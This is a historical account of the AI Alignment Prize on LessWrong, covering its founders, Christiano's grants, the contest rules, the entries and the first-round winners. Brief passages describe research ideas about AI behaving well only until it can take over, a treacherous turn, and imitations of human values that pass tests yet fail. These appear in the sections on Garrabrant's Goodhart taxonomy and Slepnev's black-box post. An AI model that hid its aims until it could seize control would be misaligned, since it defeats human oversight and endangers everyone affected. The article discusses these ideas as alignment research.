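# The AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong: how it was founded, funded and run, 2017 to 2019

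## The people behind the prize and Christiano's earlier grants

The AI Alignment Prize was a small cash contest for new, publicly posted work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones smarter than humans, pursue goals that fit human goals. Vladimir Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz announced it on the discussion site LessWrong on 3 November 2017. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also served as final judge, provided the first $5,000. The contest ran for four rounds and closed in January 2019.

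### Alignment and LessWrong in late 2017

The people behind the prize defined alignment in different words. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, wrote of ensuring that "future smarter than human intelligence" would have goals aligned with humanity's. Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, preferred "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests", which mentions neither goals nor superhuman intelligence. For funding, he narrowed this to work that advanced alignment more than AI in general and that bore on existential risk, by which he meant AI having irreversible, unintended effects on the course of society. Neither definition covered the everyday faults of 2017's machine learning systems.

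Those everyday faults were already gaining attention. Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left the NIPS machine learning conference that December with the sense that near-term AI safety was "now mainstream", according to MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the longer-term problem.

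The longer-term problem had funders too. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the foundation recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, up from a single $500,000 grant in 2016. It had made the smaller grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda, and its staff had found the technical quality of MIRI's output difficult to evaluate. Open Philanthropy explained that they changed their minds partly because one machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The foundation had paid staff and still needed an outside expert to help it judge alignment research, and anyone running a contest in the subject would face the same difficulty with far less money.

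LessWrong was one of the places where people argued about such work in public. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the site to 2006 to 2009, when MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing the long series of essays known as the Sequences. In the autumn of 2017 the site was being rebuilt. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to an open beta of the redesign and to a strategy write-up by Oliver Habryka. Several entrants to the prize later posted their work at the new version's address, lesserwrong.com. The software was still rough in late October, when posts on LessWrong (2017) included two development updates by Habryka on consecutive days, one announcing the return of bullet points, and a thread for users' impressions after one month.

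A contest on LessWrong would at least reach the right readers, both people who already followed the alignment debate and many more who had never contributed to it. The highest-scoring post on the site that October was Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", with 153 points, and Abram Demski's "Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment" had 45. Other posts that month covered the Sabbath, central banks and how to form habits.

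### The organizers and the funder

Mowshowitz belonged to that general group of essayists. He cross-posted from his personal blog under the name Zvi. Four of his pieces were among LessWrong's better-received posts of October 2017, including "Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models" and "Leaders of Men". That winter he also published a post recommending donations to MIRI, and MIRI listed it alongside similar recommendations from others.

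Slepnev posted as cousin_it, and longtime readers knew him mainly for his posts on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists six announcements. Five came from his account, and the other was a reminder by Mowshowitz.

Christiano was the only one of the three with a research programme in alignment. He was a doctoral student in the theory of computing at Berkeley when he spoke with Open Philanthropy about risks from advanced AI, and it published the conversation as *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and wrote about alignment on a blog at ai-alignment.com. In January 2017, a LessWrong commenter listed who was working on the problem. The list included MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, with "Paul Christiano's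 thinking on AI Control" as a separate entry.

Christiano wrote that the grants he offered in August 2017 were "not at all associated with or endorsed by" any organization that employed him. Mowshowitz and Slepnev attached a similar disclaimer to the prize in November.

### Paying before the work or after it

Grant-makers pay before the work is done, based on a forecast of what the researcher will do, while prize-givers pay for work that already exists. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) calls these push funding and pull funding. If nothing comes of a project, the grant-maker has lost the money, whereas under a prize the researcher has worked for nothing. Grant-makers also have to pick people, often on the strength of things applicants know about themselves and cannot easily prove, while prize-givers have to recognise good work once it is done.

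Prizes therefore suit problems where anybody can check the answer, even though nobody can predict who will find it. Even then, contestants may keep partial results to themselves and duplicate one another's effort, and people without savings may be unable to work for months on the chance of a payout. OscarD adds that if a panel decides by judgement, entrants can start optimising for what the judges like.

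The question of whether alignment was that sort of problem had come up on LessWrong ten months before the prize. In *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, which LessWrong dates to 3 January 2017, Jacob Falkovich (2017) wrote that he had decided to donate to alignment research but could not find a comparison of the groups doing it. He saw no way to tell which group would make the most progress, and he worried that the few that existed were too alike, since they "practically share a zipcode".

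He suggested the XPrize model as a remedy. The XPrize Foundation runs competitions with large purses for feats such as private spaceflight, and Falkovich listed two advantages over funding the work directly. Competitors often spend between two and ten times the purse trying to win. And because the rules specify what the winner must achieve but not how, the competitions attract people whom no funder would have thought to approach. AI safety had no XPrize because an honest competition needs a winning condition that anyone can check, and he thought nobody was close to writing one for alignment. His example of such a condition was building the cheapest spaceship that can carry three people to 100 kilometres and fly again within two weeks.

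In the eight comments under the post, readers disagreed about what to do about that. One tried to write the sentence anyway, proposing an AI that could take over a sufficiently complex video game world but goes on doing good there, in the opinion of a panel of human judges, though the panel brings subjective judgement back in. Another thought that without measurable targets, prizes were probably a bad way to make the research more varied or more effective. A third proposed a prize for devising the guidelines for an alignment XPrize.

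The most informed reply said that MIRI had talked for several years about wanting to run a prize fund if it could raise enough money. The commenter described the obstacle more specifically than Falkovich had, explaining that the most important breakthroughs at that stage gave a mostly informal idea its first, crude mathematical form, and someone then had to judge whether the mathematics captured the idea. Benchmarks were easier to design where technical progress had already occurred, but a prize for those areas might miss the most important work.

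OscarD had the same objection nine years later, and was pessimistic that anyone could specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. The November 2017 contest avoided this difficulty by relying on Christiano's judgement instead of an objective winning condition. There is no sign that Falkovich's post prompted the contest. The announcement does not mention the post, which had received only ten points.

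### Christiano's grants of 2017

Christiano had been relying on his own judgement in this way for some time. In August 2017 he offered about $120,000 for independent alignment research that year. The rate was $10,000 a month for full-time work lasting between one and twelve months, so the budget could pay one person for a year. It was roughly a tenth of what MIRI could expect annually from the Open Philanthropy grant.

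An application could be a single paragraph if it covered the proposed research, some evidence of ability (thoughtful blog comments were enough) and practical details such as timing and current employment. Christiano would then fund whatever he believed most helpful. He said his process would "not be accountable to anyone else" and that he would not try to be exhaustive. He expected to favour areas he already understood because they were easiest for him to evaluate. He also warned that many people would do better to follow a conventional career than to accept a grant from him.

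Christiano expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine learning research paradigms, or to people with unusual backgrounds. He did not ask for detailed roadmaps, which as a researcher he had often found unhelpful for open-ended projects. He was also open to part-time work or "other schemes for using money to advance our understanding of AI alignment". A contest would fit that description, though he did not mention one there.

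By August he had allocated $70,000, in one round "last October" and another in April. If that sum counted toward the year's $120,000, about $50,000 remained, enough to fund one researcher for five months. A list at the end of the document names the recipients of a preliminary round: Peter Scheyer ($20,000), Chris Pasek ($10,000) and Ryan Carey ($10,000, not yet disbursed). It dates the round to October 2017, two months after the document itself. The year is most likely a mistake for 2016, since "preliminary" matches the "first round" of the earlier passage. But Christiano later edited the text to add that he was no longer making grants, so he may have chosen these recipients in October 2017, only weeks before the prize opened.

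### Certificates of impact

The grant document also included a way to pay for work after it was finished. Christiano (2014) had proposed the underlying idea three years earlier in *Certificates of impact*. Whoever does something good issues a certificate for it, and a philanthropist who values the deed can buy the certificate and the credit. Each buyer decides independently, in hindsight, what the deed was worth. Buyers can also resell certificates, so a purchase ties up less of a donor's money than a gift would. EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* describes the work as receiving some or all of its funding "after completion rather than beforehand". Christiano had already tried this with the researcher Katja Grace in 2015, in a project called The Impact Purchase.

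In the 2017 version a grantee could finish a funded project and ask Christiano how many dollars he would have been willing to pay for the results in hindsight. The grantee then chose what share of the credit to sell him, up to half, and received

payment = (Christiano's valuation) × (share sold).

In Christiano's example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. At the end he values her output at $300,000, and she sells him 30% of it for $90,000 and continues for another six months. The original $60,000 carries over as ordinary funding for the second period, with no formal division of credit. Alice then counts herself responsible for 70% of the good her first six months did, and the funder counts 30%. The shares must add up to 100% so that donor and researcher do not both claim the same achievement.

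If he had valued the work at only $100,000, Alice might have declined. Even by selling the maximum share, she would have received $50,000, less than the first contract paid, and given up half the credit for the work. As with a prize, a good result earns a large renewal and a middling one does not, but Alice has had a salary in the meantime. The scheme therefore helps people who cannot afford to work unpaid, but it keeps the other weakness of prizes, which is that everything depends on one person's valuation.

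In a later discussion under *Certificates of impact*, one commenter also reported turning down one or two offers to buy the credit for their own work, because they were unsure whether it was wise to sell such a "nebulous right" irrevocably. A cash prize avoids that question because the winner keeps the credit.

Christiano said he wanted to use certificates in 2017 to be more precise about who had caused what and to "facilitate more effective prizes in the future". So he was thinking about prizes for alignment research at least three months before he paid for one.

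Bensinger (2018), in *Ben Hoffman's donor recommendations*, later treated Christiano's "impact purchases, prizes, and researcher funding" as variations on one approach to giving. Large donors are good at supporting established projects over many years. The funding gaps that stop an individual from trying out an early idea are often too small to be worth a large donor's time, but a smaller donor who knows the people can fill them. Bensinger wrote that such money both rewards good work and frees people who are already motivated but short of cash. A prize rewards good work directly, but it can help people short of cash only if they have already managed to finish something.

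### Who proposed the prize

The announcement, the first results notice and Christiano's grant document do not explain who first suggested the contest or how Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano came to run it together. In the November 2017 announcement, "we" meant Mowshowitz and Slepnev, who named Christiano as the source of the money. In the first results notice, *Announcement*, published in January 2018, "we" meant all three.

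The prize reused parts of the grant programme. Entrants sent their work to an address at ai-alignment.com, the domain Christiano had used for grant applications, and his list of suggested topics, *AI alignment topics*, still described what "this funding" was for. Christiano had money, an interest in prizes and an openness to other schemes, so Slepnev and Mowshowitz could plausibly have approached him with a plan for a contest, but he could just as plausibly have thought of it himself.

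## The rules of November 2017: prize money, eligibility and what counted as an entry

Mowshowitz and Slepnev set out the contest's rules in four short paragraphs, added two more on the kind of work they wanted, and dealt with harder questions in the comments as people raised them.

### The published terms

An entry had to be the entrant's own work, contain novel ideas about AI alignment, and appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December 2017. It could be any length, because "Important ideas can be short!" Entrants had until 9pm Pacific time on 31 December to submit by email or by posting a link in the comments under the announcement. The organizers promised that judging would be subjective, that Christiano would make the final decision, and that they would award the prizes by 15 January 2018. No organization backed the prize or was affiliated with it.

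The date rule applied to when a text was published, not when it was written. One commenter had an unpublished text on the subject and planned to put a draft online within a couple of weeks. Slepnev replied "Good" and offered feedback if the draft came early. Old ideas could therefore win as long as nobody had been able to read them before. That makes sense if the aim is to circulate ideas, since other researchers can't use a draft they can't read. But the contest could also end up paying for thinking people had done long before they heard of it.

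The organizers did not define "published", and in practice they accepted almost anything with a web address. People linked to posts on LessWrong, WordPress, Medium and Tumblr, and to uploaded PDFs. One entrant asked whether "publishing" on Google Docs was acceptable, and Slepnev simply acknowledged the entry. Joseph Shipman took the instruction to submit links literally and revived a blog that had been inactive for four years to have something to link to. Another entrant pasted a whole essay, "Raising Moral AI", into the comments, and no acknowledgement from the organizers appears beneath it.

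The November 2017 announcement asked for "publicly posted work" without mentioning blog posts or papers, and at least one potential entrant assumed it meant papers. In a comment on *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), this reader said they had never realised that "blog posts might count as legitimate entries" and might otherwise have submitted something.

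The organizers also did not specify whether an idea had to be new to the world, new to LessWrong or only new to its author, and some entrants were unsure whether theirs qualified. One, who was generalizing a method from a 2015 paper, asked readers to say if somebody had already thought of the approach. Another conceded that people had discussed many of the points in the entry "over and over". Slepnev acknowledged that entry like the others, so an acknowledgement meant only that the organizers had received the work, and any test of novelty had to wait for the judging.

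### How the $5,000 could be divided

The organizers committed themselves to giving $5,000 to between one and five winners. First place would bring at least $2,500, second place at least $1,000, and any other winning place at least $500. With five winners, the minimums use up the whole pool:

$2,500 + $1,000 + (3 × $500) = $5,000.

With two to four winners, some money was left for Christiano to distribute as he liked. The amount was $2,500 minus $500 for each winner, so nothing was left if there were five.

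| Winners | Sum of the minimums | Left to the judge | Largest possible first prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,500, which had to go to the only winner | $5,000 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| 4 | $4,500 | $500 | $3,000 |
| 5 | $5,000 | nothing | $2,500 |

Christiano had the most freedom with two winners, when he could split the money anywhere from $4,000 and $1,000 to $2,500 each. Every further winner left him $500 less to allocate as he chose, and with five he could only rank the entries. Even if he thought all five equally good, he would have had to pay one of them five times as much as three of the others. An equal split was impossible with more than two winners because first place always took at least half the pool.

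The rules also had no provision for a round without a winner, so somebody would receive at least $2,500 even if all the entries were poor. By contrast, an XPrize sponsor keeps the purse if nobody meets the winning condition, and Christiano could turn down every applicant for his grants. Entrants therefore knew that the money would be awarded, and the funder risked paying for weak work.

Five winners would have used up the pool, so a sixth would have required another $500 at the minimum rate. The organizers eventually named six winners and paid $15,000, which exceeded both published limits and gave every winner more than the minimum for their place.

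### Scope and the linked list of topics

Mowshowitz and Slepnev welcomed technical and philosophical work, along with strategic research on "related social, economic or political issues". They excluded general AI research. Research on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, which they called understudied too, qualified only if it concerned future intelligence smarter than humans. An entrant could therefore still use a present-day system as evidence. A study of how to fool an image classifier would not have qualified by itself, but it might have if the entrant had explained why the same fault would survive in a far more capable system.

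The announcement linked to a "non-exhaustive list" of example topics, almost certainly Paul Christiano's *AI alignment topics*. A commenter, Raemon, described the link as leading to "Paul Christiano's doc", and Christiano called his list "by no means exhaustive". The list also omits decision theory, which the entrant Caspar Oesterheld noticed was missing from the organizers' topics. Christiano's August call for grant applications contains the same list word for word, but that document is mostly about how to apply for a salary, so the separate list is the more natural thing to link.

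The list has twenty items, most of them a name followed by a question or two. One item, *informed oversight*, is about an AI whose work a human overseer has to evaluate. An overseer who sees only a finished program, for example, may miss a flaw that the AI could have pointed out. Christiano asked how to train an AI both to act and to provide the information the overseer needs to evaluate the action.

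*Corrigibility as an attractor* starts from the idea that a corrigible system, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, might also help its operators find its remaining faults. A design that began only roughly right would then improve over time, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Christiano wanted to know what this would mean formally and whether it was likely to be true.

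*The easy goal inference problem* asks whether a researcher with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how a person behaves could work out even approximately what that person wants. The problem is called "easy" because of these generous assumptions, but it remains difficult because people make mistakes, and a record of their behaviour does not show which actions were mistakes.

Under *Arguments for hardness*, Christiano asked for more precise arguments about which approaches to alignment would fail, and why. An entrant could contribute by showing that an approach would fail, without offering a replacement.

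The list did not fully match the announcement. None of its twenty items concerns politics, economics or social institutions, although the organizers had invited strategic research on those subjects. Christiano's document also kept the requirement from his grants that work advance alignment more than AI in general, whereas Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked only that the work be about alignment, which "may or may not also advance the cause of general AI research". Christiano had also excluded dangers that arise when AI interacts with other technologies that threaten human survival, a restriction that was not in the announcement. An entrant working on AI and nuclear weapons could reasonably have thought the work was eligible under the announcement but not under the linked document.

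The organizers seem to have treated the list as a source of ideas rather than a restriction. Oesterheld submitted work on decision theory anyway, saying "it doesn't hurt to try", and Slepnev called it an "amazing entry". Raemon, however, was unsure what kind of writing the organizers wanted and had at first missed the link because it was so small. This might have deterred someone less confident than Oesterheld.

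### Slepnev's rulings in the comments

Several people asked whether they were eligible. One, who already worked on alignment, asked whether to stay out because it might be better to bring in newcomers. The reply was "We certainly don't want to exclude experts!" Raemon had the opposite concern, that amateurs would see professionals entering and conclude they had no chance.

The underlying question in both comments was what the money was for. A prize paid to a salaried researcher buys nothing extra if the researcher would have published the same work anyway. But employment is a poor guide to whether they would have. A rule excluding professionals would have barred the entry from Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI. He said after the first round that it had sat in his drafts for months, about 20 percent written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize.

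Teams could enter too. Slepnev limited each person to one win but allowed any number of ideas, and suggested that submitting them as a single package might be more convenient. Some of the eventual winners won for groups of posts. Nobody asked how coauthors would share a prize, or whether somebody who won as part of a team could also win alone.

One person asked whether the organizers wanted only actionable work, or would also consider a paper showing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought, for reasons that did nothing to help solve it. Slepnev said such a paper could qualify. This was a generous reading of "advancing understanding of AI alignment", and it meant that entrants did not have to share the view in the announcement's first sentence that AI stronger than humans would be dangerous.

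Another commenter regretted having published a post a few days too early and asked about expanding it. Slepnev answered that an expansion would qualify. When asked how far it should stand on its own, he said he would prefer a self-contained entry, since one with many links to the author's earlier writings might be hard to judge unless those writings were already well known. The two answers conflicted slightly, because an author who expanded an old post into a self-contained entry had to repeat much of the old post. The judges therefore had to expect entries that mixed new material with material from before November.

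John Maxwell, who entered an essay called "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration", asked whether he could keep improving it after the deadline, accepting the risk that the judges might already have read it. Slepnev asked for a snapshot "frozen at the moment of deadline", which he thought fairest to the other contestants. Maxwell chose to leave the essay unchanged until the judging was over.

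### Two cases under the date rule

Oesterheld applied the date rule to himself, entering two pieces that he had finished or uploaded in November and December. One was a blog post about futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using markets where people bet on what will follow from each option. He argued that such a system would by default follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The other was a draft on how an AI that acts to win an overseer's approval would behave in Newcomb-like problems, where somebody has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the payoffs accordingly.

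He also mentioned a third piece, which he did not enter. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats what has worked before ends up following evidential decision theory. The citation is dated January 2018, and Oesterheld had updated the note in December, but he had first uploaded it in September 2017. He concluded that it "doesn't count for the competition". He was right under the rule's wording, which went by the date a work first appeared online.

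Garrabrant's case was less clear. On 30 December he entered *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. He had already covered much of the same material in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which was online by 3 October, a month before the contest opened. He disclosed the older post when he submitted, and wrote that anyone who wanted to measure only his contribution since November could compare the two. He said the older post lacked one of the categories, the names, some of the examples, any discussion of mitigation, and good presentation.

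His description was accurate. In the older post, somebody wants to maximize a true goal, *V*, but can observe only a proxy for it, *U*, and things go wrong at three numbered levels:

- **Level 1.** The proxy equals the true value plus random error, so the highest scores tend to include lucky errors. If value and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2.
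- **Level 2.** Proxy and value go together over most of the range but separate at the extreme. Garrabrant's example amounts to picking a whole number from 0 to 1,000, where each number is worth its own size except 1,000, which is worth nothing. Larger numbers are nearly always better, but somebody who picks the very largest gets zero.
- **Level 3.** Another agent games the proxy for its own ends. A programmer whose employer rewards lines of code can write a script that generates useless ones, and then slack off.

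In the entry, these became Regressional, Extremal and Adversarial Goodhart. Garrabrant added a fourth type, Causal Goodhart, in which raising the proxy does not affect the goal because the proxy does not cause it. For example, someone who notices that basketball players are tall will not grow taller by practising basketball. Garrabrant also wrote a section on mitigating each type. He kept other passages nearly unchanged, including one that identifies Adversarial Goodhart as the source of the danger that an AI will behave well only until it is powerful enough to take over.

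The entry therefore contained novel ideas, which was all the rule required, though much of it was not new. The new category had the weakest connection to alignment, since Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example for it. The mitigation sections and the names, which made the distinctions easier to use, have a stronger claim to novelty. Slepnev did not object to the older post and called the new one great, consistent with his ruling that expansions qualified.

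Oesterheld may have been stricter with himself than he needed to be. If his December update had added new ideas, he could perhaps have published them as a separate, expanded piece and entered that, as Garrabrant did. The rules did not distinguish between revising an old text and expanding it into a new one. They also did not require entrants to mention earlier versions, so the organizers knew about both cases only because Oesterheld and Garrabrant volunteered the information. Garrabrant's approach was arguably the better model for such a contest, since the judges could compare his entry with the earlier version and decide how much the difference was worth.

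Garrabrant also disclosed that the outline at the top of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which gives a basketball example for each type, dates from after the deadline, and he credited Raemon and others with supplying examples. Slepnev had asked Maxwell to provide a frozen copy for this sort of late change. Nobody in the comments asked Garrabrant for one or mentioned which version Christiano had read.

### The incentive to post late

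Shipman pointed out that the two-month window gave anybody who wanted to win a reason to hold work back until the end of December, because competitors could learn from entries posted earlier. The discussion, however, would benefit from seeing the work sooner. Shipman proposed that Christiano announce that authors would get credit in the judging when somebody else's later entry built on theirs in a valuable way. The credit should be enough to remove the penalty for posting early, without discouraging people from building on what others had posted.

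Nobody replied to the comment. The organizers did give people one reason to enter early, by offering feedback that authors could use to improve their entries before the deadline. This did not stop a rival from borrowing an early entrant's idea. Because the judging was subjective, Christiano could also have given the credit that Shipman wanted without announcing it, but this would not have changed when people posted, since they could respond only to a policy they knew about.

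The dates of the entries are consistent with Shipman's prediction but don't prove it, since people also finish things at the last minute out of habit. Garrabrant submitted the day before the deadline, and at least three other entrants linked to blog posts with 31 December in their addresses. One of the three, Berick Cook, later described his submission as "(scarily) close to the deadline", which doesn't sound like a deliberate delay. Shipman had posted his own entry by 12 November. No one in the comments complained of a stolen idea or described building on another contestant's entry. Mowshowitz and colleagues opened the second round in January 2018 "under the same rules as before", without the credit for early entrants that Shipman had suggested.

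## Publicity, feedback and judging in the first round

### Spreading the word

Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz asked in a comment on the announcement how to get more people to enter. He wrote that this was the first attempt, so there was "doubtless a lot we're not doing right".

The fullest answers came from Raemon and a reader called whpearson. Whpearson suggested publicizing the prize on the EA Forum and on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers, in the open threads where readers can raise any subject. Whpearson also suggested linking to existing articles the organizers would have shortlisted had the contest run earlier. These samples would have to be varied, or the entries might resemble one another. A prestigious outlet might feature the winner, whpearson thought, though perhaps only after a round or two had shown the quality was high enough.

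Raemon worried that people would mean to enter and then forget, or start and never finish, and suggested first asking for a low-effort expression of interest. People who signed up would feel slightly committed, and the organizers could remind them directly instead of posting to every Facebook group once a week. Raemon preferred reminders that were also useful, such as a reading list for people who almost had the skills to contribute. Entrants could also keep the contest in view by posting their drafts publicly, but Raemon recognized that this might not suit a competition because, as Shipman pointed out, early posters help their rivals.

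The organizers seem to have acted on little of this. Whpearson had already seen the announcement on a Reddit forum about controlling AI, and planned to post it on the Facebook page of a Danish AI safety group. Oliver Habryka, who worked on the new LessWrong, offered traffic data for the page, and the organizers asked for it. He thought posting in the relevant Facebook groups mattered most, and offered to help. He probably did, because a commenter under the January results, apparently one of the organizers, thanked "you and Oliver for spreading the news". The commenter didn't specify what Habryka had done, and "the news" may have been the results rather than the contest.

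There was no reminder on LessWrong itself. LessWrong's list of prize posts has nothing between the announcement of 3 November and the results of 15 January. In that list, a later reminder, from March 2018, is a link to Mowshowitz's personal blog, but the November announcement appears only as a LessWrong post, so he probably did not publicize the first round on his blog. The LessWrong and EA Forum posts that link to the announcement also date from 15 January or later. Someone may still have mentioned the contest in an open thread, where a comment is easy to miss.

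Some entrants advertised the contest in their own posts. Alexey Turchin included "AI alignment prize entry" in the title of a post on 25 November, according to LessWrong, and Shipman did much the same on his revived blog. Turchin's post had a score of only 3 but drew 22 comments.

The message did not reach everyone who might have entered. One reader never realised that blog posts counted. Another commented under the January results that the first announcement had gone "in one ear and out the other", and that they felt they should take part only when they saw the list of winners. It included someone they had once argued with on LessWrong and considered an equal. They were confident that the money had not motivated them, and guessed that the prize had shown that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. The sample articles that whpearson proposed might have had a similar effect in November,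 when there was still time to enter the first round.

Even so, Mowshowitz and colleagues received over 40 entries, which they said was far more than they had dared to hope for. Only about twenty appear in the comments under the announcement. The others, including those of three eventual winners, presumably came by email.

### Feedback to entrants

When someone posted a link under the announcement, the organizers usually replied with a one-line acknowledgement and asked for an email address if the person hadn't left one. The organizers then sent most of their feedback privately.

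The public comments show what happened to a few of the drafts. An entrant named Ben was generalizing a method from a 2015 paper on corrigibility. He submitted early to find out whether he was on the right track, and Slepnev emailed him. Ben later posted a new version that handled the shutdown of sub-agents better and removed a problem he called "managing the news". He did not say whether the email prompted either change.

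Garrabrant entered a day before the deadline and got his advice in public. Slepnev told him that the easiest way to improve *Goodhart Taxonomy* was to add simple real-world examples to each section. The late outline does this with examples from basketball.

Other late entrants got no feedback before the judging. In January, Berick Cook asked whether everyone who had not won could have feedback for the next round. He was told that his entry had arrived too close to the deadline and that an email was on its way. At least one other person asked and also got an email. Feedback after the results therefore went to people who asked for it, although the organizers may have written to others unprompted.

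One commenter, evidently a winner, wrote that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money and urged readers to leave them on the entries. Another admitted holding back because the entries were long and serious and seemed to need more time than a lunch break. The organizers made up for some of the missing comments with private emails, but other readers could not learn from those.

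Slepnev partly remedied that three days after the results by publishing *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). He wrote that he had sent many feedback emails and had mostly repeated one point. He compared alignment to building a bridge across a river. The near bank has materials people understand, such as mathematics and computer science. The far bank has things like desire, empathy and respect, which look usable from a distance although nobody knows how they work inside. A builder can't use these to make the bridge, because they can only be reached by crossing it.

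Slepnev objected to the obvious workaround, training a machine learning system to imitate human values without understanding them, because an imitation could pass many tests and still fail. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, show that a system can match people on ordinary cases and go badly wrong on others. A system might also behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. Slepnev wanted the system to behave correctly for the right reasons, and credited Yudkowsky with making this argument a decade earlier.

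One commenter under the post did not accept this as a standard for judging entries. They compared alignment to designing a large program, where the architect starts with vague components and specifies them later. They argued that vagueness in a component is not a strong objection at that stage. A better one would be that the finished design wouldn't do what people need, or that one component is as hard to build as the whole. The commenter added that contests might be especially good for such top-down work, since academic journals already publish research that starts from small, well-understood pieces.

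The reply, almost certainly from Slepnev, compared alignment instead to fundamental science, where understanding comes step by step. The writer judged entries by whether they added to that understanding, and thought this one opened well but then spent many pages on software design that added nothing. This is the clearest statement of a judging standard from anyone involved in the contest, and it came after the first round ended. Someone then suggested telling contestants to try to advance understanding by an inch rather than solve all of alignment at once.

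Another objection was that Slepnev's warning applied only to black boxes that nobody can reason about, and not to those whose contents are opaque but whose training method comes with strong arguments that it will work. The commenter's example of the second kind was HCH, an idealized scheme from Christiano's own research in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of the same process. Someone replied that such guarantees were possible but very hard to obtain. An entrant could have satisfied one judge more easily than another on this question.

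### The winners

Mowshowitz and colleagues published the results on 15 January 2018, the last day the rules allowed. They gave Garrabrant $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law was already widely known, they acknowledged, but breaking it down in a new way seemed "very valuable". Five other people received $2,000 each:

- **Tobias Baumann**, of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), for "Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats". The idea is to give an AI an additional goal that matters to nobody else, so that anyone trying to extort something from it will threaten that goal and not what people really value.
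- **Vanessa Kosoy**, of MIRI, for work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand a decision to an adviser when acting alone might be dangerous. Kosoy proved bounds on how far such an agent falls short of the best possible one. MIRI's newsletter lists a negative result among the winning posts, "Why Delegative RL Doesn't Work for Arbitrary Environments".
- **John Maxwell**, who had no affiliation, for "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration". The organizers wrote that they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal but found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.
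- **Alex Mennen**, also unaffiliated, for two lines of work. In one, an agent commits itself to a weaker system of reasoning so that other agents can predict it. The other concerns how to learn the goals of simple agents.
- **Caspar Oesterheld**, of FRI, for his post and paper on which decision theories would arise from futarchy and from environments like those of reinforcement learning.

Maxwell's essay was probably the target of the complaint about software design in the discussion of black boxes, since the verdict on it closely matches that complaint. If so, Slepnev thought most of the essay was unhelpful, and the judges still paid $2,000 for the rest. This supports subjective judging, because it would have been hard to reward the good part of a proposal that failed as a whole in a contest with a fixed winning condition.

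The total came to

$5,000 + (5 × $2,000) = $15,000,

three times the announced pool, for one winner more than the announced maximum. Garrabrant's share was a third, not the half or more that the original terms reserved for first place. The organizers attributed the increase to the quality and quantity of the entries. They did not explain where the additional $10,000 came from, though Christiano was the only funder they ever named for this round.

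The contest was open to everybody, but four of the six winners already worked at MIRI or FRI, both organizations in the field. Those four received $11,000 of the $15,000. The other two winners were unaffiliated.

### Who judged, and how much Christiano's taste mattered

When a reader asked whether Mowshowitz and Slepnev were the judges, Slepnev described their role as "Organizing and judging" and said they might bring in others if things went well. The rules gave the final judgment to Christiano, who also supplied the prize money and had written the list of suggested topics.

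This arrangement gave entrants a reason to write for Paul Christiano. One entrant introduced a blog post as "Not of the quality that Paul Christiano seeks". "There will naturally be a bias towards topics that I consider important", Christiano had written above the list, referring to his funding in general.

The judges also rewarded work on topics outside the list. Oesterheld won for decision theory, which was not on it, and the judges praised one of Mennen's posts as "a neat way of thinking about some decision theory problems". Baumann's work on threats doesn't clearly fit the list either. The judges were probably not looking only for answers to the listed questions.

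Oesterheld's award is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears. His draft was about approval-directed agency, an approach to AI design that Christiano had developed, and one of Christiano's listed topics concerns an agent that maximizes its principal's evaluation of its work. The draft also dealt with decision theory, the subject Slepnev was best known for, so the choice may reflect his taste as much as Christiano's. None of the six winners won for strategic research on social, economic and political issues, which the announcement had invited. The judges may have preferred technical and philosophical work, or they may have received little good work on politics and economics.

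It is not known whether Christiano read every entry or only those that Mowshowitz and Slepnev passed on. The three men did not publish scores, a shortlist or an account of any disagreement. Slepnev's feedback emails suggest that he read many of the entries closely, but there is no comparable evidence for Christiano. The judges had 15 days between the deadline and the results, and LessWrong estimated that Turchin's entry alone took 67 minutes to read, so dividing the work would have been sensible. If Mowshowitz and Slepnev did filter the entries, their opinions counted for more than the phrase "final judgment" suggests.

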